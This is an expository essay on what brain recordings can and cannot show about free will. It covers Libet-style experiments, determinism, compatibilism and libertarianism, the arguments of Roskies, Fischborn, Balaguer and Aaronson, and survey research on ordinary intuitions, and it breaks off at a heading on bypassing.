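# What brain data can and cannot show about free will

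## Freedom, determinism and the ways brain activity is recorded

Free will is the control that people have, or believe they have, over their choices and actions. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, mostly about whether it could exist in a world that follows fixed natural laws. In the 1980s neuroscientists joined the debate with brain recordings, and much of the discussion since then goes back to one simple kind of experiment. A participant with electrodes on her scalp watches a clock and moves a finger whenever she likes. She then reports where the clock hand stood when she first felt that she meant to move. She repeats this dozens of times. In the average of the recordings, an electrical signal starts building about a third of a second before the moment when she says she meant to move.

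The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who ran the classic version of the experiment, thought that the brain was preparing the act before the person was aware of wanting to act, as the philosopher Joshua Shepherd recounts in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*. Others have gone further, arguing that the conscious intention to move a finger comes too late to affect the movement, and that the same may well be true of every choice. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard has said, "We certainly don't have free will. Not in the sense we think," a remark the philosopher Eddy Nahmias quotes in *Is Free Will an Illusion?* (2014).

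Defenders of free will reply that the signal may be only a preparation or an urge, which she could still act on or let pass. *The performance of mind* points out that she had already agreed to move a finger, so only the exact moment remained open. The philosopher Adina Roskies, in *Neuroscientific challenges to free will and responsibility* (2006), argues more broadly that neuroscience is in no position to undermine the ordinary notion of freedom, which is what people without philosophical training mean when they say that someone acted freely.

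### Free will, responsibility and determinism

When a person exercises free will, her choice is up to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common explanations of this, which many philosophers combine: she was able to choose otherwise, and she was the source of what she did. A voter, for example, believes she could mark a different name on the ballot. To illustrate being the source, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) compares picking up a cup of coffee with the beating of one's heart. Both happen in the same body, but only picking up the cup is something the person does.

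Free will matters to most people because of moral responsibility. A person is morally responsible for an act, in the sense used here, if she deserves praise or blame simply for doing it, whether or not praising or blaming her would do any good. Someone who pours coffee over a colleague's papers out of spite deserves blame, but someone who spills it because a passer-by knocked his elbow does not, even though the damage is the same, since the spill was not up to him.

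Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who gets up from a televised football game to fetch a beer. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that Ted goes to the fridge. This must be the state of the whole world. If a woman stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye, a complete description of the solar system a month earlier would have missed the starlight, which was still on its way.

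Three other ideas resemble determinism closely enough to cause trouble:

- Fatalism is the belief that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. Determinism has no such consequence. Ted goes to the fridge partly because he is thirsty, and a Ted who was not thirsty might have stayed where he was.
- Predictability is a matter of what somebody could work out. A deterministic system can be so sensitive to tiny differences in its starting state that nobody could forecast it, and parts of an undetermined world could still be easy to forecast.
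- The principle that every event has a cause is weaker than determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) points out that a cause may make its effect likely without guaranteeing it, so every event could have a cause in a world where determinism is false.

Incompatibilism is the view that nobody is free if determinism is true. Peter van Inwagen and others developed its best-known argument. Ted has no say over what the world was like in 1900 or over the laws of nature, so if his trip to the fridge follows from those two things, he has no say over the trip either. A companion argument is that the trip did not ultimately begin with Ted, because the conditions that guaranteed it were in place before he was born.

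Compatibilism is the view that people can be free even if determinism is true. A compatibilist would point out that Ted wanted a beer and got one without anyone forcing him. Earlier compatibilists took "Ted could have done otherwise" to mean that he would have done otherwise if he had wanted to. That account fails, as an example in the encyclopedia shows. Danielle has a condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. When her father offers her a choice between a blond puppy and a black one, she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she was not able to. Many later compatibilists focus instead on a person's capacity to govern her conduct in the light of reasons. Danielle lacks this capacity where blond dogs are concerned, but Ted, as far as anyone knows, has it when he gets his beer. Some of these compatibilists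 no longer require that a free person could have done otherwise.

Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) combines incompatibilism with the belief that people are free, so it holds that some choices are undetermined. For a libertarian, if Ted is free, he could have stayed on the sofa even if the whole history of the world, including his thirst, had been exactly the same. The usual objection is that an undetermined choice seems to be a matter of chance, and chance gives Ted no more control than necessity does. Some libertarians answer that Ted's reasons cause his choice without guaranteeing it, and that this gives him enough control. Others hold that Ted himself causes the choice, beyond anything his reasons contribute.

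Nahmias cites a survey of almost a thousand philosophy faculty in which 59 percent called themselves compatibilists, 14 percent called themselves libertarians, and 12 percent said there is no free will. Majority opinion does not settle the matter, but a scientist who argues from "the brain is deterministic" to "nobody is free" assumes incompatibilism, and most professionals who work on the question would want an argument for it.

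### Three separate threats

Nahmias puts the scientific arguments against free will into a common form: free will requires that X be false, science is showing that X is true, and therefore people lack free will. Whether such an argument works depends on what X is, but the scientists he discusses often leave X vague or change it partway through.

It may be determinism, or it may be the fact that choices have a mechanism, meaning the organised physical parts and processes that produce a choice or movement. In a wind-up watch, for example, a spring and connected gears move the hands, and someone who understands the parts and their connections understands why the hands move. Finding the mechanism of Ted's choice would mean explaining it in the same way, by the cells and circuits of his brain.

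Discovering that the mind is a physical mechanism would not show that it is deterministic, or vice versa. Nahmias, in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will* (2010), observes that a mechanism may contain parts that behave indeterministically. Conversely, minds that no physical parts could explain might still obey strict laws of their own. Libet conflated the two ideas. He was willing to call an event "determined" if it followed natural laws, even where quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for it, which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in the philosophical debate.

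A defender of the sceptics might call this pedantry, because a brain that was very nearly deterministic would be just as worrying. Nahmias answers that near-determinism is not enough for the incompatibilist's argument to succeed. But the encyclopedia's entry on determinism has a good example that supports the sceptics' worry. It describes a world where strict determinism fails only because, once in a thousand years, a particle pops into existence somewhere within a thousand light years. Hardly anyone troubled by determinism would find this a relief, so the sceptics seem right that near-determinism would be just as worrying. They still need evidence that brains are anywhere near that regular, and Roskies and Nahmias (2016) doubt that neuroscience will supply it.

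The remaining threat is epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states are caused by the brain but cause nothing themselves. A speedometer needle rises as the car goes faster but does nothing to move the car, and on this view a conscious intention likewise does nothing to move a finger. The woman with the clock brings this threat to mind. Epiphenomenalism doesn't require determinism or any particular view of it, since an intention could have no effect in an undetermined world and could be one of the causes of a movement in a determined one.

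Nahmias separates two versions of epiphenomenalism, and brain recordings can provide evidence about only one of them. The first is a purely philosophical argument. It starts from the premise that every conscious state depends on some brain state, and concludes that the brain state does all the causing and the conscious state does none. Since the argument already assumes the link between mind and brain, finding more such links cannot make it stronger or weaker. The second version, which he calls modular epiphenomenalism, is the claim that the brain processes underlying a conscious intention occur too late, or in the wrong place, to help produce the action. This would be a case of bypassing, meaning that the person's own beliefs, desires, deliberation and decisions would play no part in producing the action. Recordings can count for or against this version because they bear on when and where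 brain processes occur.

*Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing* (Björnsson and Pereboom, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of sceptic. Some deny that the will has any effect, a position that draws on studies like Libet's. Others accept that the will has effects but deny that it ever gives people enough control to count as free, whether or not determinism is true. Proof that the woman's intention moved her finger would answer only the first group.

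### What the recordings measure

Three methods supply nearly all the data in this debate, and each of them gives something up.

Scalp electroencephalography, or EEG, uses electrodes on the head to measure voltages from currents that flow when nerve cells in the outer layers of the brain receive signals from other cells. According to *Bio-robotics research for non-invasive myoelectric neural interfaces for upper-limb prosthetic control*, one electrode registers the average activity of tens of millions of neurons after it has passed through soft tissue and skull. EEG can therefore locate changes only to within centimetres (*Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping*), although it can follow them from one millisecond to the next. The EEG signal in the finger experiment is the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in the averaged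 scalp recording that begins about half a second to two seconds before a self-initiated movement. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered it in 1964 by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen rather than the electrical activity of neurons, on the assumption that active neurons draw more blood. *The time-evolving epileptic brain network* gives fMRI's usual resolution as a few millimetres in space and on the order of seconds in time. A scanner can show that a patch of the frontal lobe was active before a choice, but it is poorly suited to determining which of two events came first when they are a third of a second apart, roughly the interval at issue in the dispute over the moving finger.

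Electrodes inside the skull avoid both limits. Surgeons implant them in people with epilepsy that drugs do not control, to find where the seizures start, and some patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes the main types: grids or strips on the surface of the brain, and thin probes that reach deeper. Both record the combined activity of the neurons in several cubic millimetres of tissue, and very fine wires at the tip of a probe can record single neurons. The electrodes cover only part of the brain, because safety limits how many a patient can have and the patient's medical needs decide where they go, as *A Gaussian Process Model of Human Electrocorticographic Data* notes. A researcher interested in another region may therefore have no electrode there. The volunteers are also few, and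 all have a serious brain disorder, so generalising from them takes some care.

### Correlates, predictors and causes

When researchers find with one of these methods that some brain activity regularly accompanies a decision, they call the activity a correlate of the decision. In its weakest sense, the word means only that the two vary together, as umbrellas and wet pavements do.

A predictor is a correlate that comes early enough, and is reliable enough, for someone to forecast the decision better than by guessing. It need not cause the decision, just as a falling barometer predicts rain but doesn't cause it. For a choice between two buttons, any accuracy reliably above 50 percent is enough. Nahmias adds that the "predictions" in one well-known fMRI study of button presses were correlations that the researchers found in the data afterwards, which is easier than forecasting a choice before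 the person makes it.

Calling the activity a cause is a much stronger claim. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List uses a definition common in the sciences, on which a cause makes a systematic difference to its effect, even after controlling for other factors that might explain the connection. Recording a signal before a movement is not enough to meet that standard, because both might result from something else, such as a general build-up of readiness in the person. Testing for a cause requires changing the signal while holding the rest steady and seeing whether the movement changes too. Even if the signal is proven to be a cause, it might only make the movement more likely, and might do so through the person's decision.

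Neuroscientists also use "correlate" in a stronger sense, which is easy to confuse with the weaker one. They often use "the neural correlate of a conscious intention" to mean the brain activity that the intention depends on or consists in. Such activity does not compete with the intention as a cause of the movement. If the woman's decision to move is something her brain does, then a recording of her brain deciding is a recording of her deciding. A sceptic who wants to show that the movement began without her would then have to find earlier activity that settles whether she will move and is not part of her making up her mind.

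## The argument that brain research cannot undermine ordinary freedom

When Roskies published her article in 2006, newspapers and magazines were asking whether brain science would do away with free will. She takes the ordinary notion of freedom to be that people are in some sense in charge of what they do, and she gives three reasons for thinking that neuroscience does not undermine it. First, the problems facing this notion are older than neuroscience. Second, brain research cannot make those problems worse, because it cannot show that determinism is true. Third, people would go on holding one another responsible even if they came to believe that brain research had shown this.

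### Problems older than neuroscience

The oldest difficulty she describes is theological. If an all-powerful God controlled people's actions, they would have no freedom. Theologians have often replied that God could control people but chooses not to. This does not solve the problem of God's knowledge, because if God already knows that Ted will get up for a beer, it seems that Ted cannot stay on the sofa, even if God leaves him alone. Determinism raises a similar difficulty without God. If determinism is false, there is still the common worry that chance would give Ted no more control.

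None of this requires a brain scanner, and Roskies concludes that learning how the brain produces choices only makes people more aware of problems they already had. But new evidence can make an old problem worse. Incompatibilists have always said that nobody is free if determinism is true, so evidence for determinism would give them a new reason to conclude that nobody is free. Similarly, a woman who has long known that a certain gene would make her ill still learns something when a test finds that she carries it. Pointing out that the problem is old therefore defends freedom only if brain research cannot provide evidence for determinism.

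Roskies infers from surveys that theories about determinism have little influence on everyday judgements of responsibility. Most people still blamed a particular wrongdoer after researchers told them that his world was deterministic. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen had expected neuroscience to change such judgements, and the law with them. In the figures Roskies cites, though, about 15 percent more people called a wrongdoer blameless when his world was deterministic, which she thinks could change verdicts where a jury has to be unanimous. People could also be wrong to keep blaming wrongdoers despite the evidence, so the fact that they do so does not show that anyone deserves blame.

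### The argument from silence

A bolder argument leaves determinism out altogether. When a juror says that a man signed a contract of his own free will, she probably means that nobody forced him and that he knew what he was signing. She is not talking about his neurons, so it is hard to see how a discovery about his neurons could prove her wrong. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Brain data undermine a notion only if they contradict something that the notion entails.
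2. Brain data reveal only the mechanism behind a choice.
3. No fact about the mechanism behind a choice contradicts anything that the ordinary notion of freedom entails.
4. Therefore, brain data cannot undermine the ordinary notion of freedom.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is a conceptual claim about what it takes to undermine a notion. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about what brain recordings can show. Premise 3 is partly conceptual and partly empirical. What a given notion entails is a conceptual question, but researchers can use surveys to investigate which notion people have.

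Premise 3 is false as it stands, because at least one sort of mechanism contradicts the ordinary notion of freedom. *"Local determination", even if we could find it* (Roskies and Nahmias, 2016) describes such a case. If a strong electric current through a person's motor cortex made her finger push a button, nobody would say that she had decided to push it. Premise 3 is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that people who call an act free are not describing a mechanism. Someone who calls a vase hand-painted isn't describing brushes or pigments, but she would have to take it back if she learned that a machine had printed the pattern. Likewise, "He signed freely" may not describe the brain at all and still be false if the signature came about through bypassing.

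Premise 1 also has a problem, because evidence can remove someone's grounds for a belief without contradicting the belief. Suppose a woman's only reason for thinking she moved her finger freely is that it felt that way, and recordings show that the feeling is a poor guide. She may still have moved freely, but she has lost her reason for thinking so. Ota (2020) makes a related argument in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, that if researchers established that unconscious brain activity precedes and causes the conscious will, the experience of acting would turn out to be inaccurate.

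Roskies says that most ordinary people are not compatibilists. She cites evidence that even young children think a person could have done otherwise, although she notes that people's verdicts on particular wrongdoers look compatibilist. If the ordinary notion of freedom is even partly libertarian, it entails that some choices are undetermined, and evidence that earlier brain activity fixes every choice would contradict it. Roskies therefore does not, and could not, rely on the ordinary notion being neutral about determinism. Her argument requires that brain research never produce that evidence.

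### Why recordings cannot settle determinism

Much of what neuroscientists observe looks random. A nerve cell typically signals the next cell by releasing small packets of a chemical, and the best current models treat variation in both the number of packets and the cell's firing as chance. This does not rule out a deterministic brain. The random-number generator in an ordinary computer program uses a fixed rule to produce digits that look random. The variation in the packets could similarly come from deterministic events too small and too numerous for anyone to track.

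Chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow rapidly, makes such cases harder to recognise. A standard example starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The rule leaves nothing to chance, but the gap between two sequences that start close together roughly doubles at each step, on average. Two sequences that start a millionth apart have usually lost all resemblance after about twenty steps, so someone who could measure *x* to only six decimal places could forecast only the early part of the sequence.

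Finding chaos in the brain also would not show that the brain is deterministic underneath. In a 2015 online exchange with the philosopher Marcelo Fischborn, Roskies pointed out that chaotic behaviour can arise from undetermined events as well as determined ones.

The opposite mistake is to infer determinism from regularity. On the interpretations of quantum mechanics that most physicists favour, nothing settles in advance when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Tables and billiard balls still behave reliably because large numbers of chance events tend to average out. When independent events are added together, the typical variation in the total, as a share of the total, shrinks with the square root of the number of events. For counts of radioactive decays, it is about 10 percent when the expected count is a hundred and 0.1 percent when it is a million. If quantum chance averages out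 in this way below the scale of neurons, a brain could look perfectly regular even if determinism is false.

In *The Neuroscience of Free Will*, Roskies (2021) argues that both mistakes arise because researchers can test for determinism only by checking whether they can predict what happens, and determinism and predictability don't always go together.

Roskies adds a second obstacle: how densely the brain is connected. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers know all their connections, yet the wiring is extremely complicated. A human neuron has a thousand to ten thousand connections, and no part of the brain works in isolation. When a cell does something unexpected, the cause may be real chance or a signal from somewhere the researcher is not recording. To tell which, the researcher would need complete knowledge of every neuron and its connections, and Roskies thinks neuroscience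 will never have it.

I think these arguments show that brain recordings can neither prove determinism nor, as a libertarian might hope, reveal an undetermined choice. But scientists seldom prove their generalisations, and a sceptic about free will might settle for evidence that earlier brain activity *probably* fixes every choice.

Roskies refers the question to physics, but physics does no better by the stricter standard. In *Why the Classical Argument Against Free Will Is a Failure*, published in The MIT Press Reader, the philosopher Mark Balaguer explains that quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some outcomes. Einstein thought that a deeper layer of reality must determine those outcomes, while Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg thought that nothing does. Balaguer thinks nobody has good evidence for either view.

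### A brain that is "effectively" deterministic

Roskies argues that neuroscience cannot reveal determinism, but she concedes that it can indicate that the brain is "effectively" deterministic, whatever is true of the universe. In such a brain, chance events among atoms and molecules would cancel out, laws would describe activity on a larger scale, and someone who knew the brain's past activity could reliably predict what it would do next.

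Suppose neuroscientists showed that, during the football match, Ted's brain is in a state that will take him to the fridge, except for a one-in-a-trillion chance that some quantum event will keep him on the sofa. Determinism would then be false, but only barely, as in the world with the stray particle. A libertarian who says that Ted could have stayed on the sofa means more than that an accident this unlikely could have kept him there. By allowing that neuroscience could establish such a finding, Roskies gives up the claim that brain research could never threaten a libertarian notion of freedom.

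Her wording leaves it unclear whether she thinks neuroscience has already shown this or only that it could, and her evidence supports at most the second. The mechanisms she describes from current neuroscience involve randomness throughout, and her later point about connections suggests that nobody could collect the knowledge needed for reliable prediction.

Roskies also has an answer that would work even if the brain were effectively deterministic. People already predict one another's behavior from character and aims, and their view of one another as agents depends on this ability. Holding people responsible also involves seeing them as the cause of what they did. More evidence that people behave in lawful ways should therefore not count against their freedom. A compatibilist can accept this without giving anything up, but someone with libertarian intuitions would have to abandon part of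 what they believed. So the answer defends a revised notion of freedom, although Roskies set out to defend the one people already have.

### Determinism on a smaller scale

Fischborn (2016), in *Libet-Style Experiments, Neuroscience, and Libertarian Free Will*, argues that a sceptic doesn't need to show that the whole universe is deterministic. Libertarians want certain choices to be open, and a much weaker claim than universal determinism would rule that out. His simplest example of what he calls a statement of local determination is that whenever a certain pattern of activity occurs in anyone's brain, that person will decide to push a certain button. A neuroscientist could look for such a pattern without taking a position on fundamental physics.

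A discovery like this would damage some libertarian views more than others. Roderick Chisholm held that a person acts freely only if she could have chosen otherwise, so on his view nobody with the pattern in her brain would push the button freely. Robert Kane requires open alternatives only for what he calls self-forming actions, the choices through which people shape their own characters. On Kane's view, a woman who became honest through such choices can freely hand in a lost wallet, even if her character now leaves her no alternative.

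A law about button presses would hardly threaten Kane's view, so Fischborn adds the general thesis that before every choice there is a brain event of a type that always leads to that choice, no matter whose brain it occurs in. If this were true, there would be no self-forming actions, and neither Chisholm's kind of freedom nor Kane's would exist, even if determinism were false elsewhere in the universe.

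Fischborn does not think anyone has found even one such law. Libet stored recordings only from occasions when the participant moved. Such data can show that a signal comes before movements, but a law would require a movement to follow every time the signal occurs. In the fMRI study of button presses, the brain activity predicted the participant's choice correctly only about 60 percent of the time, which rules out a law. A better experiment might be to produce the brain activity artificially and check whether the decision always follows. Another, which Fischborn takes from one of the fMRI researchers, is to predict a decision in real time and ask the participant to change her mind.

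Roskies and Nahmias reply that experiments of this kind could not succeed even in principle. Their best argument concerns the size of the network needed to make a decision. Neuroscientists might find that a certain neuron always fires after three others do, but a pattern that small is not a decision. A network big enough to make a decision is so complex that it will probably never be in exactly the same state twice, and another person's brain may produce the same decision in a different way. There would then be no repeatable pattern on which to base a law.

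They also argue that passing a point of no return does not make a decision unfree. A driver sees a traffic light turn yellow and accelerates. A moment later she is going too fast to stop, but she was free when she decided to go through.

Their other main objection is that nobody has offered an argument from local determination to the absence of freedom. The standard incompatibilist arguments start from the distant past, which no one has any control over. A brain state from a few moments ago is different, because the participant may be in that state partly because they agreed to join the experiment.

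This seems right about a single button press, but it does not work against Fischborn's general thesis. If every choice is fixed by a brain event, one such event fixed the participant's choice to join the experiment, and others fixed the earlier choices that led to it. A brain event also fixed the first choice she ever made, as a small child, and no earlier choice of hers can have produced that event. Chance events in the outside world may have affected her later, but those were not up to her either. An incompatibilist could build an argument on this without assuming that the universe is deterministic. Roskies and Nahmias allow in a note that someone might develop an argument from causes beyond a person's control. Compatibilists would reject it, as they reject the standard arguments for incompatibilism.

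Fischborn (2017), in *Neuroscience and the possibility of locally determined choices*, agrees that local determination is unlikely. He explains that his claim was about which science could discover it. If a pattern of brain activity fixed a choice, neuroscience could show it, just as physics could show that time travel is possible if it is, while sociology could show neither. He adds that the threat to freedom depends on incompatibilism, which he does not argue for.

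In the 2015 exchange, Roskies had objected that this makes the claim trivial. The claim is modest, but she was defending a very strong thesis, that neuroscience cannot provide evidence bearing on whether libertarianism is true. The reasons she and Nahmias give for doubting local determination include the number of connections in the brain and the differences between one brain and another. These are findings of neuroscience that could have come out differently. Nahmias came close to granting the point in the same exchange when he wrote that Kane's theory would be in trouble if neuroscientists gathered enough evidence that quantum chance never influences the interactions of neurons, though he would be surprised if they did.

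### Balaguer's open question

Balaguer thinks the whole issue is empirical. In *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism* (2009), he argues that theses much weaker than universal determinism would refute libertarianism, but that there is no good reason to believe even those.

He also narrows the choices that matter. *Sapolsky Freedom and Libertarian Freedom* explains that a person strolling through a park does not consciously decide on each step, and that when one option is obviously best, her decision may be determined or close to it. Libertarians like Balaguer look for freedom instead in "torn decisions", in which someone has reasons for several options, cannot tell which is best, and chooses anyway.

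On this view, people have libertarian freedom if some of their torn decisions are wholly undetermined at the moment of choice. Balaguer says it is a "wide open" empirical question whether any decisions are undetermined in this way, one about the causes of certain neural events. He sees no good reason at present to answer it either way, according to passages from his book quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

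Roskies and Balaguer therefore agree that nobody has shown people's choices to be determined. She thinks neuroscience is unsuited to settling the question, whereas he thinks it has not settled it yet. Balaguer's position leaves freedom more vulnerable to future discoveries. It also faces the obstacles that Roskies describes. Whether a torn decision was undetermined may be an empirical question about neurons, but if researchers can test only for predictability, they may never be able to answer it.

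Existing experiments are poor evidence about torn decisions. *Why Libet-Style Experiments Cannot Refute All Forms of Libertarianism* points out that they study choices in which a person has no reason to prefer one option over another. Libertarians who confine freedom to special kinds of choice regard the choices studied so far as irrelevant, so only a new kind of experiment could refute their view.

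### Prediction in place of determinism

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) prefers to set determinism aside because anyone can reconcile it with any evidence. A religious person can say that God has an encyclopedia of all future events that only God can read, and a secular person can say that the present contains hidden facts that determine whatever the measurable facts leave open. Aaronson thinks a thesis compatible with every possible observation is too weak to threaten anyone's freedom.

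He would be troubled by a machine that really predicted what people were going to do. So he replaces the question of free will with the question of how accurately any machine allowed by the laws of physics could predict a person's choices without destroying her brain. He cheerfully calls this a bait-and-switch. In his view, philosophical questions have nearly always become answerable through this kind of replacement, as when Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether one could pass for a human in a typed conversation.

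Aaronson accepts what he calls weak compatibilism, the view that people can be free in a universe governed by impersonal laws. He rejects strong compatibilism, the view that they could be free even if a machine predicted all their choices and they could check its predictions afterwards.

Aaronson uses "prediction" to mean giving accurate probabilities where certainty is impossible. Physicists cannot say when a radioactive atom will decay, but they can state the odds exactly, and he thinks this kind of unpredictability has nothing to do with freedom. He is looking for unpredictability to which nobody can reliably assign odds. Even the weather arguably doesn't qualify, since forecasters can give reliable odds of rain. Balaguer, by contrast, accepts a connection between freedom and ordinary chance.

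If Aaronson is right, the argument about determinism protects ordinary freedom from brain research much less than Roskies hoped. Brain recordings cannot show whether the universe is deterministic, but they can show how well a machine predicts people. If those predictions kept getting more accurate, the debate about free will would change even if physicists never settled Einstein and Bohr's dispute over determinism.

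Whether prediction would take freedom away is less clear. Aaronson acknowledges that many people would still call their actions free if a computer in the next room had predicted them days in advance, as long as they had made the choices themselves. One of his own arguments seems to support their view. He says that a perfect predictor of a person, Alice, would have to respond to every situation just as she would, and he can find no practical difference between such a machine and a second copy of her. A copy of Alice would presumably predict her choices by weighing the same reasons she does. Aaronson describes several ways in which this would be unsettling, but it would hardly show that her reasons made no difference.

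### How much evidence to ask for

In the 2025 Scientific American article *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, Roskies and the neuroscientists Aaron Schurger and Uri Maoz deny that brain research has disproved "conscious free will", meaning that people's conscious decisions determine what they do. They report that they regularly receive e-mails, often desperate ones, from people disturbed by claims that it has. Since wrongly denying free will would do real harm, they want scientists to demand strong evidence before making such claims. Philosophers of science call the potential harm from such errors inductive risk.

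Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that people lack free will. Let *a* be the harm done by announcing this if it is false, and *b* the harm done by keeping quiet if it is true. The expected harm of an announcement is (1 − *p*)*a*, and the expected harm of silence is *pb*, so an announcement is worth making only when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* must exceed one half. If a false announcement is nine times as bad as a mistaken silence, *p* must exceed nine-tenths. But *p* depends only on the evidence, and the e-mails do not change it. Scientists can therefore use inductive risk to decide when to make an announcement, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that people are free.

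Even as advice about prudence, the argument is incomplete because it leaves out one of the two possible harms. If nobody deserves blame, staying silent also harms people, including prisoners whose punishment rests on the belief that they deserve it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that courts justify imprisonment largely in this way. It also reports serious doubts about whether other researchers can replicate the studies that linked weaker belief in free will to worse behaviour. Given both harms, it is no longer obvious how much evidence to require before telling people that nobody deserves blame.

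The Scientific American article also contains arguments about the quality of the evidence, which do not depend on whether people mind losing free will. Pressing a button for no reason may reveal little about the decisions for which people hold one another responsible. An accuracy of 60 percent may reflect a leaning towards one button before the person has decided. Some digital filters leak later information into earlier parts of a recording, so a program can appear to predict a choice that has already affected the data.

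Schurger, Roskies and Maoz conclude that any predictive accuracy short of near-perfect may be ambiguous. This ambiguity weakens arguments for free will as well as arguments against it. A person might already have settled on the left button while poor recordings kept a program's guesses to 80 percent accuracy, so a mediocre score does not show that her decision was still open.

Roskies's view has shifted since 2006, when she wrote that neuroscience was in no position to undermine the ordinary notion of free will. According to the 2025 article, clear evidence that people settle on their decisions without being aware of it would disprove conscious free will. That evidence would not depend on determinism, so the arguments about chaos and quantum chance do not counter it. Whether it would also undermine the ordinary notion depends on whether people who call an act free mean that the person consciously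 decided to do it.

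## What people mean by acting freely

Philosophers on both sides of the debate about determinism have claimed that ordinary people agree with them. Robert Kane wrote that most people start out as natural incompatibilists and that only clever arguments can change their minds. The compatibilist Daniel Dennett wrote that when people hold someone responsible, they do not care whether he could have done otherwise. Neither claim rested on a survey, but researchers have since put such questions to students and online volunteers. Their answers bear on premise 3 of the argument from silence, that no fact about mechanism contradicts the ordinary notion of freedom.

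### Jeremy and the supercomputer

In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) avoided the word "determinism" because students in their early surveys took it to mean "the lack of free will" or thought it had to do with being resolute. Instead, they described a future supercomputer that can deduce what will happen from all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a certain bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does.

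Seventy-six percent of the Florida State University undergraduates who read this story said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. The researchers wondered whether students answered this way because they disapproved of the robbery, so they gave other students versions in which he saves a child from a fire or goes jogging. Sixty-eight percent said he saved the child of his own free will, and 79 percent said the same about the jogging. When asked about responsibility, 83 percent of students blamed him for the robbery and 88 percent praised him for the rescue.

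The groups were small. The 76 percent was 16 of 21 students, so the true figure among such students could be from about 55 to 90 percent. But the pilot surveys nearly always gave between 70 and 85 percent, and so did a second story, in which genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Identical twins, Fred and Barney, grow up in different adoptive families, one selfish and one kind. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000 and thinks about what to do. Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it. Of 34 students, 26 said that both twins acted of their own free will.

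Answers about the ability to do otherwise were less consistent. Two-thirds of students said Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank, but most said he could not have chosen to leave the child or to skip his jog. Some students may therefore think a person can act freely without being able to choose otherwise. But no student answered questions about both acting freely and choosing otherwise, so the survey cannot show that anyone holds this view.

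### Abstract questions and terrible crimes

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) found that the answer can reverse when the question changes. They asked University of Utah undergraduates to imagine Universe A, where earlier events completely cause all later ones. John's decision to have French fries there had to happen, given the past. Universe B is the same except that the past does not completely cause human decisions, so Mary, who also orders French fries, could have ordered something else. More than 90 percent of students said our universe is more like B.

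The researchers then asked some students whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 percent said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of this group, 72 percent said he was fully morally responsible. When the researchers cut the story to one sentence about a stabbing, the figure was 50 percent.

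Nichols and Knobe think that most people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, but that their emotional reaction to a horrifying crime overrides it. To separate the effect of emotion from the effect of concreteness, they asked people about two particular wrongdoers in Universe A. A clear majority said that a man who rapes a stranger could be fully responsible, but most said that a man who cheats on his taxes could not be. Most people said that either man could be fully responsible in Universe B.

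This explanation does not easily account for Jeremy's jog, since jogging makes nobody angry, yet 79 percent of the Florida students called it free. Nichols and Knobe give less weight to answers about "free will" because they regard it as a philosophers' term whose meaning to other people is unclear. Their own story also makes it clearer than the supercomputer story does that each decision had to happen. But they asked about *full* responsibility, and a student who denies that the tax cheat is fully responsible may still think he deserves some blame.

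Nichols and Knobe also consider the possibility that emotion produces the compatibilist answers without distorting them, because it is part of how people normally judge responsibility. People whose illness impairs their emotions sometimes make bizarre moral judgements, which suggests that removing emotion does not leave purer moral reasoning. Nichols and Knobe still lean towards the view that emotion distorts the answers. In a small final experiment, they told 19 people that the abstract answer conflicts with the verdict on Bill and asked which they would keep. Ten kept the abstract answer and nine kept the verdict.

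The conflict extends beyond American campuses. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) reports that people in diverse cultures reject determinism but disagree about whether it would undermine responsibility. Someone can therefore reject determinism without being an incompatibilist.

The most recent overview, Lam and Yeung (2025) in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, covers 36 psychological studies with 10,176 participants. In one of them, Wisniewski and colleagues surveyed 900 Americans and 900 Singaporeans. Only 31 percent of the Americans believed in determinism, against 59 percent of the Singaporeans, but more than 80 percent of each group believed in free will. Many Singaporeans therefore believed in both, which suggests compatibilism, but 92 percent of the Singaporeans and 86 percent of the Americans accepted both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition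 of free will. Ordinary people may not have a settled opinion about determinism. Evidence from outside the United States is also limited, since 29 of the overview's 33 studies with known nationalities drew mainly on Americans.

### The bypassing hypothesis

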